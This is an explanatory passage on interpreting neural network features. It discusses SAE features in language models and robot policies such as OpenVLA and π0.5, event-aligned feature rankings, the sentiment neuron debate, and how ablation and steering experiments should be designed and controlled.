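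Consistent effects were rare in both groups. Only 25 of the 10,632 value-like features with enough data shifted the predictions in a single direction, though between 14% and 36%, depending on the SAE, showed some low-dimensional pattern. Of the 239 pointer-like features (counting a feature once for each task and SAE), three shifted the predictions in a single direction and three showed a low-dimensional pattern. The rest were diffuse or fitted no category. These counts depend on the researchers' choice of thresholds, but only a very loose threshold would make single directions common.

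The pointer-like features still affected the model's answers. In one task, the model had to find two trigger words in a list and give the label that the prompt had assigned to them. On questions the model normally got right, removing nine pointer-like features from one SAE lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features with similar activation strength and frequency lowered it to only 93.6% on average. Removing the pointer-like features reduced accuracy more than removing the controls in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, although in the closest case accuracy was 95.7% without the pointer-like features and 98.3% without the controls.

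A viewer could therefore read a gallery correctly, label the feature "copying", and learn from an ablation that the model depends on it, and still not know which word the feature will promote next.

### Ranking robot features by events

Features in a robot policy have no list of favoured words to consult, because the policy outputs movements. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, by Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, describes a way to choose which features to test. The method starts from moments in the robot's behaviour and looks for features whose activation changes at those moments.

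The researchers ran OpenVLA and π0.5 on the simulated LIBERO tasks and reduced the path of the robot's hand in each run to about four to seven *keyframes*. An algorithm picks the fewest points such that straight lines between them stay within a fixed distance of the real path. It uses only the arm's motion, so the SAE can't influence which moments are chosen, but it misses anything that leaves the path unchanged, such as an object slipping in the gripper.

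Next, they grouped each task's keyframes into recurring events. They described each keyframe by the surrounding camera images, the hand's position, the gripper's state and the progress through the episode. Position alone may not distinguish two events, since a robot can grasp one object and release another in nearly the same place. They kept groups that occurred in at least half of a task's runs.

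They then compared each feature's activation trace with three templates, over a window from five steps before the keyframe to five steps after it. With $\delta$ as the distance from the keyframe in steps, the templates are

$$q_{\text{pulse}}(\delta) = 1 - \frac{|\delta|}{6} \qquad q_{\text{up}}(\delta) = \begin{cases} -1 & \delta < 0 \\ +1 & \delta \ge 0 \end{cases} \qquad q_{\text{down}} = -q_{\text{up}}$$

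The pulse fits a feature that spikes at the event, and the other two fit a feature that switches on or off there. After subtracting each template's mean and scaling it to length 1, which gives $\tilde{q}$, they computed

$$s = \max\left(0,\ \sum_{\delta=-5}^{5} \tilde{q}(\delta)\, a_{t+\delta}\right)$$

where $a_{t+\delta}$ is the activation $\delta$ steps from the keyframe at step $t$. A feature that stays at 9 throughout the window scores 0 on every template. One that rises from 0 to 2 at the keyframe scores about 3.3 on the step-up template, even though its average activation is only 1.1. The researchers used the best template for each event in each run, then averaged over runs and events.

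Jin and colleagues compared this *event-aligned* ranking with three others. Two rank features by average activation, one within the event windows and the other over the whole task. The third picks features at random from those that fire at least once and that no other ranking selected. They set one feature at a time to zero for whole runs, using the top five from each ranking for OpenVLA and the top three for π0.5. The table gives the change in success rate in percentage points, with ranges over four layers for π0.5.

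| Part of the policy | Normal success | Event-aligned | Average near events | Average over task | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | −19.2 | −4.2 | −4.5 | +0.7 |
| π0.5, image-and-text backbone | about 97% | −0.7 to −2.7 | 0.0 to −2.2 | −0.2 to −2.8 | −0.3 to −1.0 |
| π0.5, action expert | 96.4% | −81.2 to −96.4 | −96.2 to −96.4 | −96.2 to −96.4 | −0.7 to −23.4 |

Editing features that changed at events lowered OpenVLA's success rate far more than editing features that were merely active. The normal success rate comes from 400 runs and each edited rate from 1,000, so a difference of about five points could arise by chance if the runs were independent. The drops of 4.2 and 4.5 points are within that range, but the 19.2-point drop is well outside it. Three of the five event-aligned features accounted for nearly all of the effect.

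The two activation rankings shared 95% of their selections with each other, but the event-aligned ranking shared only 5% with each of them. Testing only the most active OpenVLA features would therefore have missed almost all of the ones that mattered.

Top-activating galleries show examples chosen by peak activation, which differs from average activation. The experiment therefore tests activation strength as a guide to causal importance, but doesn't test exemplars or replays directly. Jin and colleagues did not rank features by peak activation or ask anyone to pick features from clips. The event-aligned score is closer to what a viewer looks for in a replay, which is a trace that changes at a recognisable moment. Ranking features by peak activation on the same runs would be a useful addition.

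The ranking also doesn't show that a feature controls the event it follows. For 30 event clusters on OpenVLA, Jin and colleagues zeroed each cluster's top feature on the task that supplied the event and on a different task. Success fell by 17.8 points on the original task and 17.3 on the other. They suggest that the features are used for movements common to many tasks, such as reaching and grasping. It may also be that the policy can't work without these features.

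### Results that complicate the ranking

In π0.5, the choice of ranking hardly mattered. Single features in the backbone had little effect however they were chosen, perhaps because the backbone influences the arm only through the action expert. In the action expert, every scored ranking led to near-total failure, so the results can't show which ranking is best, only that these features matter more than random ones.

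Scaling a feature down gave little finer control than removing it. Jin and colleagues multiplied action-expert features by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and success jumped from near zero to normal over a narrow range of $\alpha$. A test at a single value of $\alpha$ could therefore make the same feature look indispensable or irrelevant, depending on the value chosen.

Replacing a policy's activations with an SAE's reconstruction can lower its success rate even when no feature is changed. When Jin and colleagues did this at layer 31 of OpenVLA, success fell from 68.0% to 34.8%. At three earlier layers it fell to almost zero, even though the reconstructions explained between 91% and 99.9% of the variance. π0.5 kept a success rate above 95% at every layer they tried. They avoided this damage in their ablations by changing only the selected feature's contribution to the original vector,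 but the SAE still fails to capture something OpenVLA needs.

Success rates can also hide changes in how a robot does a task. Jin and colleagues amplified three ranked and three random features from the action expert and measured how high the robot lifted a bowl. At 1.5 times its normal activation, one of the random features raised the lift by 6.1 cm on one task, and the robot still succeeded in all 30 runs. A ranked feature raised it by 7.2 cm on another task, and the robot succeeded in all 20 runs. The rankings had therefore missed a feature that clearly changed the movement without causing the robot to fail.

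These were the best results from a small screening, so they probably overstate the typical effect. In a follow-up with other features and 30 new starting positions, amplifying one feature by the same factor raised the bowl by only 0.9 cm. Amplifying a second feature raised a milk carton no higher than amplifying a random feature did. When Jin and colleagues gave the policy an unrelated instruction that involved no manipulation, amplifying the bowl feature did not raise the bowl. Amplifying the feature could adjust a lift already under way, but there was no sign that it could start one.

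### The sentiment neuron

Language-model researchers met the same difficulties with a single unit. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained an LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon reviews. When they fitted a simple classifier to the units' values, one unit stood out as a measure of whether a review was positive or negative.

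Radford and colleagues made persuasive replays by colouring IMDB film reviews according to the unit's activation, from red for negative to green for positive. The colour followed the tone from passage to passage. They chose the six displayed reviews at random, but from 100 with especially high contrast. They also plotted the unit's final value for all the reviews, and the values formed two well-separated humps, one for positive reviews and one for negative. This plot is better evidence than the six replays because it includes the ordinary reviews.

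Classification accuracy supported the label too. A threshold on this one unit classified 92.30% of the IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues took this to suggest that the unit held almost all of the model's information about sentiment. OpenAI's post about the work, *unsupervised sentiment neuron*, adds that the model performs worse the less a text resembles a review.

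They then steered the unit by fixing it at +1 or −1 while the model wrote. The printed samples mostly match the chosen sentiment. One written at +1 begins "Best hammock ever!", and one written at −1 describes a purchase as "A waste of time and money." Some of the negative samples also contain praise. The unit evidently influences what the model writes, but a table of samples doesn't show how large the effect is.

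*On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (Donnelly and Roegiest, 2019) tested whether the classifier needed the unit by deleting it from the classifier's inputs and retraining the classifier.

| Inputs to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
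| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

The classifier's accuracy hardly changed without the sentiment neuron. It also usually did better on the Stanford sentences with 100 randomly chosen units than with the sentiment neuron alone, across 1,000 such draws. So the other units carry plenty of information about sentiment, and Radford and colleagues were wrong to infer from one unit's accuracy that they didn't. Still, the sentiment neuron alone came remarkably close to the accuracy of 100 units.

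The unit stayed in the language model throughout this ablation, although the ablation is often described as removing the neuron from the network. The retrained classifier learned to use other units. Donnelly and Roegiest showed that the unit isn't necessary for reading sentiment from the model's memory, which leaves open whether the model needs it to write a consistent review. Holding the unit at a neutral value while the model continues a negative review would test that.

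They also found that adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every Stanford sentence lowered the classifier's accuracy from 91.76% to 52.17%. A classifier that used each unit's average over the whole sentence still got 89.13%. The final values, which the first classifier used, reflect the latest words, as one would expect if units such as the sentiment neuron follow the local tone rather than the sentence's overall sentiment.

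Later work looked for directions instead of single units. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* finds that, in a range of models, one direction captures most of the sentiment in a text. Interventions showed that this direction has a causal effect, both in toy tasks and on the Stanford sentences. The original label described something real, but a single unit should not have been expected to capture all of it.

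### Backup pathways

An ablation can fail to change behaviour because another part of the network does the same job. Steering can fail because the feature works only in combination with others. Suppose two features influence whether the mug robot closes its gripper:

| How the policy decides | Ablating one feature during a grasp | Turning one feature up when both are off |
|---|---|---|
| The gripper closes if either feature is on | The gripper closes as usual | The gripper closes |
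| The gripper closes only if both are on | The gripper stays open | Nothing happens |

Ablation alone would lead a team to dismiss both features in the first case, as would steering alone in the second. The sentiment neuron results resemble the first case, although the steering and deletion experiments used different systems.

Ablating several features together can reveal that they compensate for each other. In the π0.5 backbone, zeroing one random feature at layer 0 lowered success by an average of 0.7 points. If these effects added up, zeroing 16 would lower it by about 11 points. When Jin and colleagues zeroed 16 random active features, success fell by an average of about 46 points, and on one set of tasks it dropped to 8%. Features that compensate for each other would explain this, but so would a policy that tolerates small disturbances and fails under large ones. At layer 16, zeroing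 16 features had almost no effect, probably because the change has few later layers through which to reach the action expert.

A robot can also recover from an ablation by using new images of its surroundings. If the ablation makes it miss a grasp, it may see new images and try again, so the final success rate may not show the miss. Counting the grasps in each attempt at the task would reveal it.

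### Edits the network never normally meets

Strong steering can produce activations that never occur in normal use, and the network's response is then weak evidence of the feature's usual role. The model that could only repeat "hair" is an example. Setting a feature to zero can be just as unusual. Many SAE features are at zero most of the time, but the features with the highest average activation in π0.5's action expert are presumably on at almost every step, so zeroing one of them gives later layers a combination of activations they have rarely or never received. Replacing the feature's value with its value from a similar moment in another run would be a milder test.

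In robots, the effects build up over time. A small error puts the arm in the wrong place, so the next image shows an unfamiliar scene and the policy's next action may be worse. Jin and colleagues measured this by zeroing a top-ranked action-expert feature for different lengths of time, starting from positions where the normal policy always succeeded.

| When the feature was zeroed | Success |
|---|---|
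| Last 10 steps before the normal finish | 83.9% |
| Last 30 steps before the normal finish | 71.1% |
| An earlier 30 steps, when the feature was most active | 58.3% |
| The whole run | 16.7% |
| Random feature, last 30 steps | 91.7% |

Most of the collapse in the earlier experiment therefore came from keeping the edit in place for the whole run. Short edits are easier to interpret because the team can apply one at a chosen moment, such as the approach to a mug, and see what changes before the robot reaches unfamiliar positions.

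### Choosing a fair comparison

Any large enough disturbance will make a robot fail, so a team needs to know what an unrelated edit of the same size would do. Jin and colleagues' random features don't show this, because a randomly chosen feature may be at zero for most of a run, and zeroing it at those times changes nothing. Hoang and colleagues used better controls, random features matched to the tested ones for how often and how strongly they fire.

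Jin and colleagues also compared a selected SAE feature in π0.5's action expert with other directions, using edits of equal length. Reducing the feature to 60% of its activation lowered the success rate from 99.0% to 77.0%. Editing along the most event-aligned of 64 random directions lowered it to 89.0%, and editing along a direction from principal component analysis lowered it to 79.5%. The SAE feature did the most damage, but the random direction did nearly half as much, and the difference between the feature and the principal component is within the margin of error.

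None of these edits, including the one to the SAE feature, had a clear effect on OpenVLA. The 19.2-point drop came from setting features to zero, and Jin and colleagues report no comparison of equal size at that strength. Swann and colleagues also report none for steering F128 and F1902. The event-aligned ranking did find features that matter to OpenVLA, but it is uncertain how much of the drop comes from what those features represent.

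### A causal test for the mug feature

Suppose the mug team still suspects that its feature helps to close the fingers. To test its earlier prediction about ablation, it can run the policy from the same 100 new starting positions under four conditions, making each edit only during the approach and the grasp. The results might look like this:

| Edit | Arm reaches the mug | Fingers close on it |
|---|---|---|
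| None | 98 | 96 |
| Mug feature set to zero | 97 | 41 |
| Another feature with similar activity set to zero | 97 | 93 |
| Random direction, change of the same size | 95 | 88 |

These numbers would be good evidence that the feature contributes to closing the fingers. The arm still reaches the mug, so the policy hasn't broken down, and neither control has nearly as large an effect. If the fingers instead closed 90 times with the feature at zero, the team should ablate it together with other features that fire during grasps before concluding it does nothing.

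To steer the feature, the team would raise its activation in small steps, within the range it reaches in normal runs, while the open gripper hovers over a mug, and then repeat the test over an empty table. If the fingers close in both places, the feature probably closes the gripper whether or not there is anything to grasp, and "close the fingers" describes its effect better than "grasping a mug". If they close only over the mug, the effect depends on the scene, much as a copying feature's effect depends on the prompt.

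The team should then repeat the test with a newly trained SAE, because two SAEs can divide the same activations into different features. When Jin and colleagues trained OpenVLA and action-expert SAEs from different random seeds, at most two of the top five event-aligned features matched between any two seeds. In the action expert, zeroing the top features of each new SAE still lowered success by a similar amount, so the causal result was more stable than the list of features.
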